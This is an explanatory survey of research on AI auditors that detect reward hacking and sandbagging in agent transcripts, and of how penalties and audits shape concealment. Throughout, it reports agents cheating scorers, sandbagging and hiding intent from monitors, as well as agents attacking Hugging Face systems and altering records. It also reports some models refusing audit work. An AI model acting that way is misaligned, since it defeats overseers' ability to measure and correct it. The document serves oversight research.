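A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and its cards also report separate tests for reward exploitation. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on both.

*Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of that card, reports that Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems under ordinary instructions and 20.0% when told not to exploit the tests. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview cheated 3.8% of the time when given the same kind of instruction, and Opus 4.6 cheated 31.6% of the time.

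The newer model was clearly better at following an instruction not to cheat, but its advantage without that instruction is less certain. All four coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have had as few as 40 problems, and the gap between 37.5% and 45.0% would then be three problems. Since the problems are impossible, these rates are also weak evidence of how often either model cheats on work it can do honestly.

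In later cards, Anthropic gives overall results from its automated audit. In July, it described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on that audit, and in September it reported a slight regression for Claude Mythos 5.1. But an overall score can hide a weakness in one area. For example, Opus 5 cheated far more often than Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's tests.

By November, the audits had become harder to interpret. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, describes a check for evaluation awareness that doesn't rely on the model mentioning a test. An investigator used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal state in each audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test appeared to influence the model's behaviour. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with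 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

The figure comes from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, in which cheema (2026) objects that the card gives almost no indication of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The objection is fair. If the model only worded its answers more carefully in those transcripts, the audit's conclusions could stand, but if it declined to cheat when it otherwise would have, the audit may have missed a serious fault in a large share of its scenarios.

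## AI auditors that read the records of agent runs

Reading the records of ordinary work avoids the problem of agents recognising tests, because nobody staged the work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, applied this approach to 8,600 transcripts of real coding work. Judge models searched the transcripts for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their actions.

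An auditor that reads the record of a run can use only what is in the record. It can't go back and rephrase a request, as Petri can. Its accuracy is also hard to measure, because nobody knows which runs contain a cheat until someone has read them carefully.

### METR's labelled transcripts

METR (2025) had this difficulty with the auditors it used in its own evaluations, so it built MALT, a collection of transcripts labelled for misbehaviour. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them, including every run labelled as misbehaviour and 1,014 honest runs. METR presumes the other 8,229 runs are honest but expects about 6% of them to be mislabelled, so it tests auditors only on the reviewed transcripts.

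In 103 of the runs, a model got around the task's constraints without being prompted to. One agent had to speed up a script that trains a model, but it skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model. METR found such runs by investigating unusual scores, searching for words like "cheating" and "hack", and using automated classifiers. A cheat that earned an ordinary score and left no obvious words in the record was less likely to get into the collection. An auditor's recall on MALT is therefore probably higher than its recall on agent runs in general.

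METR also looked for sandbagging but found no severe cases, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage its work or refuse certain kinds of task, and to avoid getting caught through its code or answers. The model often mentioned these instructions in its written reasoning, which would have given the auditor an easy clue. METR therefore had a second model edit the reasoning so that the intention seemed to be the agent's own, changing "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task", for example. The second model also edited all the other reasoning in MALT, so that an auditor couldn't identify the sabotage by traces of editing.

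Even after the edits, many of these agents wrote out their plans for sabotage explicitly, which a model that had learned to underperform without being told to might not do. In the AI Security Institute's auditing game, the sandbagging models imitated weaker models so closely that their answers contained no obvious hints of deliberate underperformance.

METR's auditor splits a transcript into chunks and puts the first five messages before each one, so that every chunk comes with the task description. A model then gives a score from 0 to 10 and a reason for it. Lowering the threshold for flagging a run catches more misbehaviour but also flags more honest runs. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, the best auditors caught 87% of the reward exploitation and 78% of the sandbagging.

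Some of the missed exploits were obvious. In one run, an agent that had to speed up a calculation changed the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. The agent described the change in a code comment as a trick to shrink the measured time. The auditor, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrote in its explanation that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

### What newer auditors caught

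A year later, Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026) repeated METR's test with two of the original auditors and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward exploitation and about 80% of the sandbagging. Detection of reward exploitation had clearly improved since METR's test, but detection of sandbagging had hardly changed.

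The difference makes sense because an agent that cheats a scorer usually has to write code to do it. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 noticed that its program shared a software library with the grader. It changed the scoring function so that every submission would pass, and explained in its reasoning why this would work. Sandbagging may leave no comparable evidence. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from its auditors, they became worse at finding sandbagging but not noticeably worse at finding reward exploitation. In the most subtle cases, the agent thought about whether to underperform and then did nothing unusual, so without the reasoning the run looked the same as an honest one.

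Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors, but both models refused to classify the transcripts. A different prompt might have avoided the refusals, but Hall and Thompson kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

### 1,960 cheats among 6,860 flags

Suppose a company has 100,000 agent runs to audit, and the agents cheated in 2% of them. This rate is realistic, since METR found cheating in 18 of 789 runs by GPT-5, or 2.3%. An auditor with 98% recall flags 1,960 of the 2,000 cheating runs. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 honest runs. Only 29% of the 6,860 flags are correct, and checking them all at ten minutes each would take more than 1,100 hours.

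The company could raise the threshold to reduce the false alarms, but it would miss more cheating. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case, though they can be extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

To make that estimate, the company has to know the auditor's error rates. If p is the true share of runs with cheating, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then the share of runs that the auditor flags is

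q = rp + f(1 − p)

which rearranges to

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Here q is 6.86%, so p is (0.0686 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05), or 2%. The company recovers the right rate without knowing which flags are correct.

The estimate of p is very sensitive to f, because most flags come from honest runs. If the company had measured the 5% rate on about 1,000 honest runs, as many as MALT has, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 1.3 percentage points, and the estimate of p could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 3.4%. False-positive rates also vary between kinds of work. Gabor and colleagues found a rate of 1% when GPT-5 judged solutions to programming puzzles, while METR found 4.6% on its longer and more complex tasks. A company that used the 1% rate for work where the 4.6% rate applied would estimate that agents cheated in 5.6% of runs when they really cheated in 2%.

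Checking a random sample of the flags gives a much better estimate. If people read 500 of the 6,860 flagged runs and found that 29% were real cheats, the company could estimate the total number of cheats among the flags and then adjust for the auditor's recall. Allowing for sampling error, the estimated cheating rate would be about 1.7% to 2.3%, and the company would no longer need to know f. It would still need a good figure for recall, which is harder to get because it depends on how many cheats the auditor missed.

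### Judges, hidden tests and file checks

In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues compared a judge model with two simpler checks that a company might use instead. The comparison used solutions from three coding agents to 154 programming problems.

For the first check, they held back up to ten tests per problem and ran them after the agent had finished. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward exploitation, three were rough methods that worked for only some inputs, and four were honest attempts. Three of the honest attempts were too slow, and the fourth did not handle an unusual case.

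Hidden tests also missed some misbehaviour. Three of Claude Code's rough methods passed every visible and hidden test because the tests covered too few cases. In other runs, Claude Code hard-coded a few answers but still failed the visible tests, so a search limited to successful runs would have excluded these runs.

The second check flagged any change to the test files. It found one real case, in which Gemini CLI edited the testing script, although its solution would have passed the original. Most of its other flags were for Gemini CLI deleting the script after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up.

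The judge read only the problem and the final code. Human reviewers had classed 12 of 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code as reward exploitation. As the judge, GPT-5 missed two of the 12 and wrongly flagged three honest solutions. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test, which the judge couldn't see. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, missed six. The reviewers read all the flagged solutions but only a sample of the others, so any cheat that escaped every check would probably have counted as honest.

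Gabor and colleagues think that short programming puzzles are easier to judge than work on large projects. One reason may be that agents doing longer work often fail honestly, and an honest failure can look like cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested this with a task in which an agent has to match orders to delivery records. The agent's score is the share of listed orders that it has marked complete. Suppose there are six orders. One agent works through all six, gets three wrong and marks all six complete. Another handles only three orders, all correctly, but marks all six complete. A third handles three correctly, marks those complete and removes the rest from the list. All three agents get full marks with half the work done properly, but only the first was honest.

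Kezendirane had several auditors read 60 runs, which included 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures. With one prompt, a small Llama model caught four of the cheats and flagged none of the failures. With another prompt, it caught 13 cheats but also flagged 20 failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, caught nine cheats and flagged one failure. A program with two simple rules caught all 14 cheats and flagged one failure, but Kezendirane had written the rules specifically for the two exploits used in these runs.

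Neither model performed well on an exploit that the prompts didn't mention. In 30 scripted runs, an agent raised its score by adding orders to the list and completing them. Gemini usually described this correctly but never flagged it. The Llama model, given the full record, flagged all 25 runs in the larger of the two sets, but its explanations described things that the agent hadn't done. In practice, nobody would read Gemini's accurate descriptions because the runs weren't flagged, and a person checking Llama's explanations might dismiss a correct flag.

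### How much the written reasoning helps

Auditors that read whole transcripts see more than the code, including the agent's explanation of what it is doing. Bercovich and colleagues measured how much this helped on their collection of Terminal-Bench exploits. At a 5% false-positive rate, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the exploits when it could read everything, but the transcripts still showed the attackers' instructions to cheat. After the researchers rewrote the transcripts to remove explicit references to hacking, GPT-5.4 caught 62%. When they removed all of the agent's commentary, leaving only its actions and their results, it caught 44%.

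The drop from 62% to 44% is probably the better measure of what the reasoning contributes. It is larger than the effect METR saw for reward exploitation in MALT, but METR had few cheating runs with visible reasoning. The exploits may also have differed. Some in Terminal-Bench look like ordinary engineering shortcuts, and an auditor may need the agent's explanation to recognise them as exploits.

A much cheaper detector depends even more on the reasoning. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* used the same collection to train a 14-million-parameter model on a laptop. At a 5% false-positive rate, the model caught 83% of the exploits in a cleaned set of test transcripts, compared with 71% for a large judge model. The researchers roughly estimate that checking 100,000 runs would cost about $1,000 with the judge and about 10 cents with the small detector.

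Without the agent's reasoning, the small detector caught only 9% of the exploits. A version trained on actions alone caught 23%, and most of the exploits it missed consisted of commands that honest agents also use, such as listing and reading files. The small detector could be a useful first filter for agents that write out their reasoning, but it would usually miss exploits by agents that don't.

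### One command among hundreds

Detectors often do best on short transcripts. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) combined data from eleven earlier collections and tested six inexpensive models on part of it. The best had an AUC of 0.962, but the study left out every transcript longer than 32,000 tokens, and many of the remaining examples were single answers. On MALT and another collection of agent transcripts, four of the stronger models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the other sources, mostly because they missed more cheats. Their recall fell by 25 to 28 points.

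The length of a record itself seems to make auditing harder. Kezendirane cites a finding by Martin and Roger that the best auditors miss subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when the actions come after 800,000 tokens of harmless work.

HackBench, Meta's collection of research-agent transcripts, is probably the most demanding detection study of 2026, because the transcripts are very long and the labels mark the exact commands used to cheat. For *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) built it from 169 runs of machine-learning research. An auditor has to list the commands involved in the cheat, and there is often just one.

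The researchers had trouble collecting enough natural cheats, so only 41 of the transcripts contain one. For the other 128, they started with an honest transcript and had a model insert commands that cheated, such as adding the test data to the training data. The model then changed the later output so that the inserted commands appeared to have worked. Two other models checked the results, and people settled any disagreements.

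| Auditor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7% | 54.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 54.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% |

These figures are averages across the transcripts. In an average transcript, Claude Opus 5 found nearly three quarters of the cheating commands, and about 30% of the commands it listed were not cheating. These results aren't directly comparable with those on MALT, where an auditor only has to say whether a run contains misbehaviour. An auditor that flagged the wrong command in HackBench could still have been right that the agent cheated.

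HackBench also can't measure how often an auditor flags an honest run, because every transcript in it contains a cheat. Its natural cases may favour GPT-5.6 Sol, which screened the transcripts for candidates that people then checked, so any natural cheat it missed was left out.

Some cheating is hard to confirm from any transcript, because the transcript may not show which files the verifier read or where the final score came from. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) recorded this information on the machine running the benchmark and used it to decide whether each agent had exploited a flaw. It reports 96% accuracy on runs that people had labelled, compared with 36% for a detector that saw only the transcripts. Since 69% of the labelled runs contained cheating, a detector that flagged every run might have beaten 36%, so the comparison probably understates what a good transcript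 auditor can do. The extra evidence is still valuable, and a developer who controls the machine can collect it fairly easily.

### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the scorer. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

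OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt, examine what the agents had done. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the incident and the problems with their method.

The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Albergotti estimates that the transcripts alone contained as much text as 10,000 novels (*Humans can't fight AI with AI*, 2026). The researchers had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these agents often directed agents of their own. The work used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI supplied for free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

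GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the investigating and was also one of the models involved in the incident. It accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and nearly all the others ran on an internal research model that the researchers couldn't query.

The analysts made some plain mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. METR expects there were other errors that nobody caught. Checking was hard because the original messages and the analysts' reports were difficult to follow, and the reports often didn't put the most important findings first.

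The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change sound harmless. The first analyst didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the agent had approval "from the board", which was the message board the agents were using to plan the attack.

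Neither analyst had clearly lied, and the researchers saw no specific evidence that either had played down the deception on purpose. But the researchers could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them elsewhere, and they weren't confident they would have noticed. It had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to protect them. The agents under investigation had also altered some of the records.

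Some of the report's findings depend less on the analysts' judgement than others. To find out how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered, the researchers tried to trace each of 100 randomly sampled messages to the action that had sent it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A person can check this result by looking at a few of the matches. An analyst's account of why an agent joined the attack is much harder to check, and a sympathetic reading would also do the most damage there.

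Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", and Albergotti took it as evidence that using AI to keep other AI in check doesn't yet work well enough. The researchers think a person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But they didn't have that time, and they say an investigation of this size would have been completely infeasible without AI.

### How much AI investigators find by themselves

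The benchmark in *How good are slop-vestigators?* (September 2026) measured how well AI investigators do without people directing them. It used another incident, in which OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on a German wiki, and on which human researchers had already published a report. The benchmark gave the wiki's logs to twelve models, asked each one to work out what had happened, and compared the results with 38 findings from the human report. The overall score also included a mark for how well the model's summary conveyed the main story.

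Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, at 51.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol improved with more time, scoring 29% with ten minutes and 38.8% with thirty, and it did best with two hours. GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.4%, partly because it was poor at choosing what to report. Its coverage rose by six percentage points when it could write a longer report.

The models lost marks for leaving out things that the human investigators had considered important, and a true finding missing from the human report would have earned nothing, so a score near 50% doesn't mean that half of what the models wrote was wrong. The test was easier than the Hugging Face investigation in one respect, because the models started with a fixed set of logs, while METR's team had to realise that its first set of transcripts was incomplete and ask OpenAI for more.

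The researchers looked for signs that models protect their own developer. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to trace the agents to an AI company. They were still less likely to do so when the researchers changed the logs to make the agents seem to be Anthropic's, which loyalty to OpenAI would not explain. GPT-5.6 Sol did somewhat better on these findings with the altered logs, scoring 24% instead of 15%, but the researchers found no statistically significant bias towards any company. In a discussion of the results, they put the chance that the OpenAI models were covering up for the agents at about 5%.

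An investigator could reduce the risk by using models from a different developer, but those models may refuse the work. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every request in this benchmark. Claude Opus 5 switched to the older Opus 4.8 partway through all three of its two-hour runs, so part of the best score belongs to the older model. Filters meant to prevent hacking also interfered with METR's analysis at first, and OpenAI had to give METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters.

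## How audits change the behaviour they look for

An auditor that only reads records doesn't change how agents behave, but developers usually want to act on the cheating it finds. An obvious step is to withhold the reward from any run it flags. The auditor's verdict then becomes part of the score, and training reinforces whatever raises the score, including cheating that the auditor misses.

An auditor might catch 80% of blatant cheats but only 30% of subtle ones. If both kinds used to earn the full reward and flagged cheats now earn nothing, a blatant cheat earns 20% of the reward on average and a subtle one earns 70%, so training makes subtle cheats more common. If an agent goes from only blatant cheats to only subtle ones, the share that the auditor flags falls from 80% to 30%. This looks like a large improvement to the developer, even if the agent cheats as often as before. The shift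 can happen without the agent planning it, as long as its behaviour varies enough for training to reinforce the cheats that the auditor misses.

A better auditor restarts the process, because training then favours whatever that auditor misses. Beigi and colleagues deliberately set up such an arms race between their Hacker and Auditor, but one can also start unintentionally. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its intent while still cheating. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares this to restrictive deterrence, a pattern in criminology in which offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend instead of stopping.

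### When a penalty favours concealment

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a simple model of reinforcement learning to work out when this should happen. The penalty in the model is the loss of the reward, which is worth 1. Concealed cheating then pays more than open cheating if

d₀ − d₁ > c

where d₀ is the chance that the monitor detects open cheating, d₁ is the chance that it detects concealed cheating, and c is the cost of concealment. With detection rates of 80% and 30%, concealment is worthwhile unless it costs at least half the reward.

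On a task with no honest solution, the penalty stops cheating only if d₁, the share of concealed cheating that the monitor catches, is greater than 1 − c − k, where k is the amount that cheating itself subtracts from the agent's payoff. If c and k are both 0.05, the monitor must catch more than 90% of concealed cheating. On a task that the agent is confident it can solve, honest work has a higher payoff and the penalty works as intended. But in Hochberg's main example, the agent switches to concealed cheating once it thinks the task has more than an 8% chance of being impossible. A developer who tested the penalty only on easy tasks would therefore overestimate how well it works.

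Repairing the verifier so that an exploit no longer earns reward removes the incentive to hide it. However, developers tend to repair the flaws that their monitors detect, so flaws that the monitors can't detect may survive.

### Keeping an auditor out of training

A developer can keep a second auditor whose verdicts never affect the reward, so training cannot directly teach the agent to evade that auditor.

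Comparing the auditor used in training with one that wasn't can show whether the cheating has stopped or only become harder to detect. Suppose 5% of runs contain concealed cheating, and the training auditor catches 10% of those runs while the other catches 60%. The first would flag 0.5% of all runs and the second 3%. If the cheating had stopped, both rates would be close to zero, apart from false alarms. Hochberg calls this comparison the divergence test.

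Disagreement between two auditors is not a reliable sign of cheating. Auditors with different false-positive rates will disagree even if no agent cheats. They may also agree while cheating continues, if the behaviour that evades one also evades the other. Hochberg cites experiments in which models trained against one detector also evaded some detectors not used in training. A copy of the same judge with a different prompt is therefore a poor choice of second auditor. An auditor that looks at other evidence, such as results on hidden tests, is more likely to catch what the first one misses.

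Hochberg's analysis of 266 published training runs illustrates the value of other evidence. The models trained on coding tasks with a detector's score as a penalty. By the end, the detector gave 119 of the runs a low score for deception, but in 75 of those the model's pass rate was more than 10 percentage points higher on the visible test than on the full set of tests. Scoring the same outputs through a frozen copy of the original model flagged 52 of the 119 runs, including 42 of the 75 with large gaps. Of the 67 runs that passed both checks, 33 still had a large gap. Low detector scores were therefore poor evidence of working code, though a large gap doesn't prove that the model cheated deliberately.

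When a developer keeps an auditor out of training, its flags don't change the reward, so the agent keeps earning reward for cheats the developer already knows about. Training may reinforce those cheats until someone repairs the task. Hochberg also points out that in the experiments by Baker and colleagues, a model trained on its monitor's verdicts was more capable early in training than one trained without them. A developer who gives up that feedback may end up with a weaker model for a while.

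According to Hochberg, OpenAI lets runs flagged by its misalignment monitors keep their rewards and stay in training, because it wants to avoid training agents to hide misbehaviour. It is also expanding the graders that judge how an agent completed its task. If those graders lower the reward for cheating they detect, they will create the pressure to hide it that OpenAI has tried to avoid with its monitors.

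An auditor can also lose its independence without affecting a reward, if a developer uses its flags to choose between models. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, that version may cheat less, or its cheating may be harder for the auditor to detect. Hochberg therefore recommends keeping the auditor out of this choice as well. This rule is hard to follow because developers will want to act on an auditor's findings. It is probably safest to investigate a flag and fix its cause, then measure the result with evidence that nobody used to choose the fix.

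### The Gans and Holden model

Hochberg's main model assumes that a caught agent loses only its reward. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (October 2026), the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden consider a developer who can set a much larger penalty and audits only some runs at random. The agent in their model chooses whether to break the rules and how much effort to spend on hiding the violation.

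An invented example shows how their main results arise. Honest work pays 0, cheating gains 10, and the penalty for a detected cheat is 100. An audit catches 80% of open cheating. The agent can pay 2 to conceal its cheating, which cuts the chance that an audit catches it to 30%. If the developer audits a share a of runs, the agent's expected payoffs are

open cheating: 10 − 80a

concealed cheating: 8 − 30a

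The agent chooses whichever pays most, or works honestly if both are below zero.

| Share of runs audited | Payoff from open cheating | Payoff from concealed cheating | What the agent does | Share of cheating runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.4 | 7.4 | Cheats openly | 1.6% |
| 5% | 6.0 | 6.5 | Conceals its cheating | 1.5% |
| 20% | −6.0 | 2.0 | Conceals its cheating | 6.0% |
| 27% | −11.6 | −0.1 | Works honestly | No cheating to catch |

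Raising the audit rate from 2% to 5% makes the agent conceal its cheating, and the share of cheats caught falls slightly, from 1.6% to 1.5%. The developer runs two and a half times as many audits, catches fewer cheats, and might conclude that the agent has improved when it cheats just as often. The agent starts concealing its cheating at an audit rate of 4%. Above that, the share caught rises with the audit rate and passes 1.6% when the audit rate reaches about 5.3%.

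The extra audits can still deter some agents. An agent that gains only 3 from cheating would cheat openly at an audit rate of 2% but work honestly at 5%. Gans and Holden's first result is that stronger auditing deters some agents and leads those that still cheat to hide it better. The agents that still cheat can also do more harm to others.

The audit rate needed to deter the agent is

a = max[(G − c) / d] / P

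where G is the gain from cheating, c is the cost of concealment, d is the chance that an audit catches the cheat, and P is the penalty. The maximum is over the agent's ways of cheating. Open cheating gives 10 / 0.8, or 12.5, and concealed cheating gives 8 / 0.3, or about 26.7. Dividing the larger number by the penalty of 100 gives an audit rate of about 27%.

With a penalty of 1,000, the required rate is about 2.7%. Penalties for people are limited by what they can pay, but a developer can raise an agent's penalty by writing a larger number into its training objective. Gans and Holden therefore conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent, provided the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't find out in advance which runs will be audited.

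False alarms make deterrence harder. If an audit also wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, the expected payoff from honest work falls below 0, and the required rate in the example rises from about 27% to 32%. If the auditor flagged honest work as often as concealed cheating, no penalty could deter this agent, because the penalty would reduce both payoffs equally.

Suppose instead that concealment removes all the evidence. Concealed cheating then has a payoff of 8 whatever the audit rate or the penalty, so neither can deter it. The developer has to make the evidence harder to remove, make the agent give up more to conceal its cheating, or reduce what it gains by cheating. In *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, Nordqvist (2026) advises companies to check where they keep an agent's records and whether the agent can change them.

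### If the agent knows when an audit is coming

The 2.7% audit rate deters cheating only if the agent has to choose before it knows whether it faces an audit. Suppose it can give up 1 unit of reward to find out. It then works honestly in the 2.7% of runs with an audit and cheats in the other 97.3%, earning about 8.7 on average after subtracting that unit. No audit catches it, so increasing the penalty makes no difference.

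The developer in the example would have to audit at least 90% of runs to make this strategy unprofitable. Gans and Holden prove more generally that when an agent can buy this information, there is a minimum audit rate that larger penalties can't reduce. Rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable to this strategy, because the agent often learns that it is free to cheat.

An agent that recognises staged tests can behave well during them and still exploit rewards in its ordinary work. A developer can instead audit records of ordinary work, choosing which records to check only after the work is finished, when the agent can no longer change what it did.

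The agent can also influence which runs the developer audits if that choice depends on the agent's own reports. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied this with synthetic agents that always chose their best response. When audits were proportional to what the agents reported, the agents did best by leaving things out. Auditing without regard to the reports restored full honesty, and doing so in even 10% of cases brought truthful reporting to about 98%. This gives developers who mainly audit suspicious runs a reason to add a random sample of ordinary-looking ones, although trained language models may not respond as neatly.

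### Paying an agent to stop

An agent with an impossible task has little reason to be honest if only a finished task earns credit. It gets no credit for stopping, so if the worst punishment for cheating is also no credit, and trying to cheat has no other downside, cheating is never worse than stopping. It is better whenever the agent might not be caught.

Gans and Holden think this helps explain the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which METR and Redwood Research investigated. No OpenAI model had ever solved most of the tasks that the agents discussed. Many agents already had the answer they needed but expected a check on how they had obtained it. They kept attacking other systems partly to learn about that check and defeat it. Graber (2026), in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, reaches a compatible result with a different theoretical model, in which no agent attacks unless it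 is confident enough that such a check exists. In fact, OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the mere expectation of an audit encouraged the behaviour that audits are meant to prevent. These theoretical models were built to fit a known incident, so the fit is only modest evidence that they would predict another.

In the invented example, giving the agent a credit of 4 for stopping and correctly reporting that the task is impossible lowers the required audit rate from about 27% to 13%. If concealment removes all the evidence, penalties can't work, but a credit still can. Concealed cheating is then worth 8 to the agent, so a credit of more than 8 makes stopping the better choice.

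A generous credit gives the agent an incentive to report difficult tasks as impossible. Hochberg's model includes random checks on these reports. With too few checks, the agent reports tasks it could have solved, but with too many, it may return to concealed cheating when it is unsure. The right number depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses, which can't be determined from the monitor's own flags.

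The order of the changes may also matter. Hochberg also simulated a single neural network that handled all the tasks. When the credit and the penalty began together, honest reports failed to replace concealed cheating in about half of the runs with a simple training method and in all of the runs with Adam, which is widely used to train language models. Giving credit for honest reports from the start of training prevented this failure in nearly all runs. The network was far simpler than a language model, but developers could test the same change at little expense.

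### Whether agents respond to penalties

Gans and Holden assume that the agent understands the audit and chooses the option that brings it the most reward. Reinforcement learning can push a model towards such choices, but a penalty mentioned only in an agent's instructions may work quite differently.

The training evidence is mixed but gives penalties some support. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model with 8 billion parameters and penalised shortcuts using a detector based on the model's internal activations. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the model still produced honest, correct solutions. The detector also remained accurate as the model changed. This fits the theory that a penalty should work when the agent cannot easily evade the detector. But the model's instructions encouraged shortcuts,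 and it rarely took them otherwise, so the results may apply less to habits that a model learns by itself.

The runs that Hochberg reanalysed suggest something similar. Without a detector penalty, 21 of 29 runs ended with a gap of more than 30 percentage points between scores on the visible test and the full set. At the highest penalty, 13 of 90 did. Hochberg acknowledges that the results don't show that penalties increased concealment. Training against a monitor risks making matters worse, but it doesn't always do so.

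Penalties stated in an agent's instructions have worked less well. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to recommend a supplier. A regulation required a certified one, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the models obeyed every time.

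The researchers then told the models that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Seven of the twelve models obeyed the rule less often, while the other five continued to obey it every time. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. Comparing costs does not explain the drop, because a possible fine could not make breaking the rule more attractive, and an agent that only compared costs would have broken it in both cases. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

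When the models broke the rule, they were usually open about it. Across the study's more than 6,000 violations, 96% of the models' explanations mentioned the regulation. The agents had no reward at stake and had not trained against this audit, so the study is weak evidence about concealment. But it shows that describing a weak audit to an agent can be worse than just stating the rule.

Agents may not learn from a punishment they have just received. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, ran a simulated town of Grok agents that could steal, fight and report crimes. In one study, after half of all sanctions, the punished agent committed another crime within about an hour of game time. However, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and its instructions had prompted its behaviour, so this is close to a case study of one badly instructed agent. A rule that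 blocked crimes before they took effect reduced them to zero in every run. The researchers designed the system that enforced this rule, but the result is also expected, because the rule made the crimes impossible.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), letting players punish each other did not make language models more cooperative. People contributed about 12 more tokens in the final round when punishment was allowed, while the models contributed 0.25 to 2.32 fewer.

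The Gans and Holden model is more useful for designing a training objective than for predicting how an agent will react to a warning. Even in training, a large penalty can affect only the behaviour that the agent tries and the auditor catches. A developer would have to measure the effect rather than assume that a penalty ten times larger allows a tenth as many audits.

### How cheating spreads between agents

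An audit can also change the behaviour of agents it never examined, if they see its findings. Vaid tested this in the November 2026 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, often with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

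Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. With gpt-4.1, a single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

Catching cheats reduced cheating by later agents but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agent saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected. Of those 172 agents, 59 (34%) cheated anyway. In another experiment, Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible. Copying fell from 96% to 68%.

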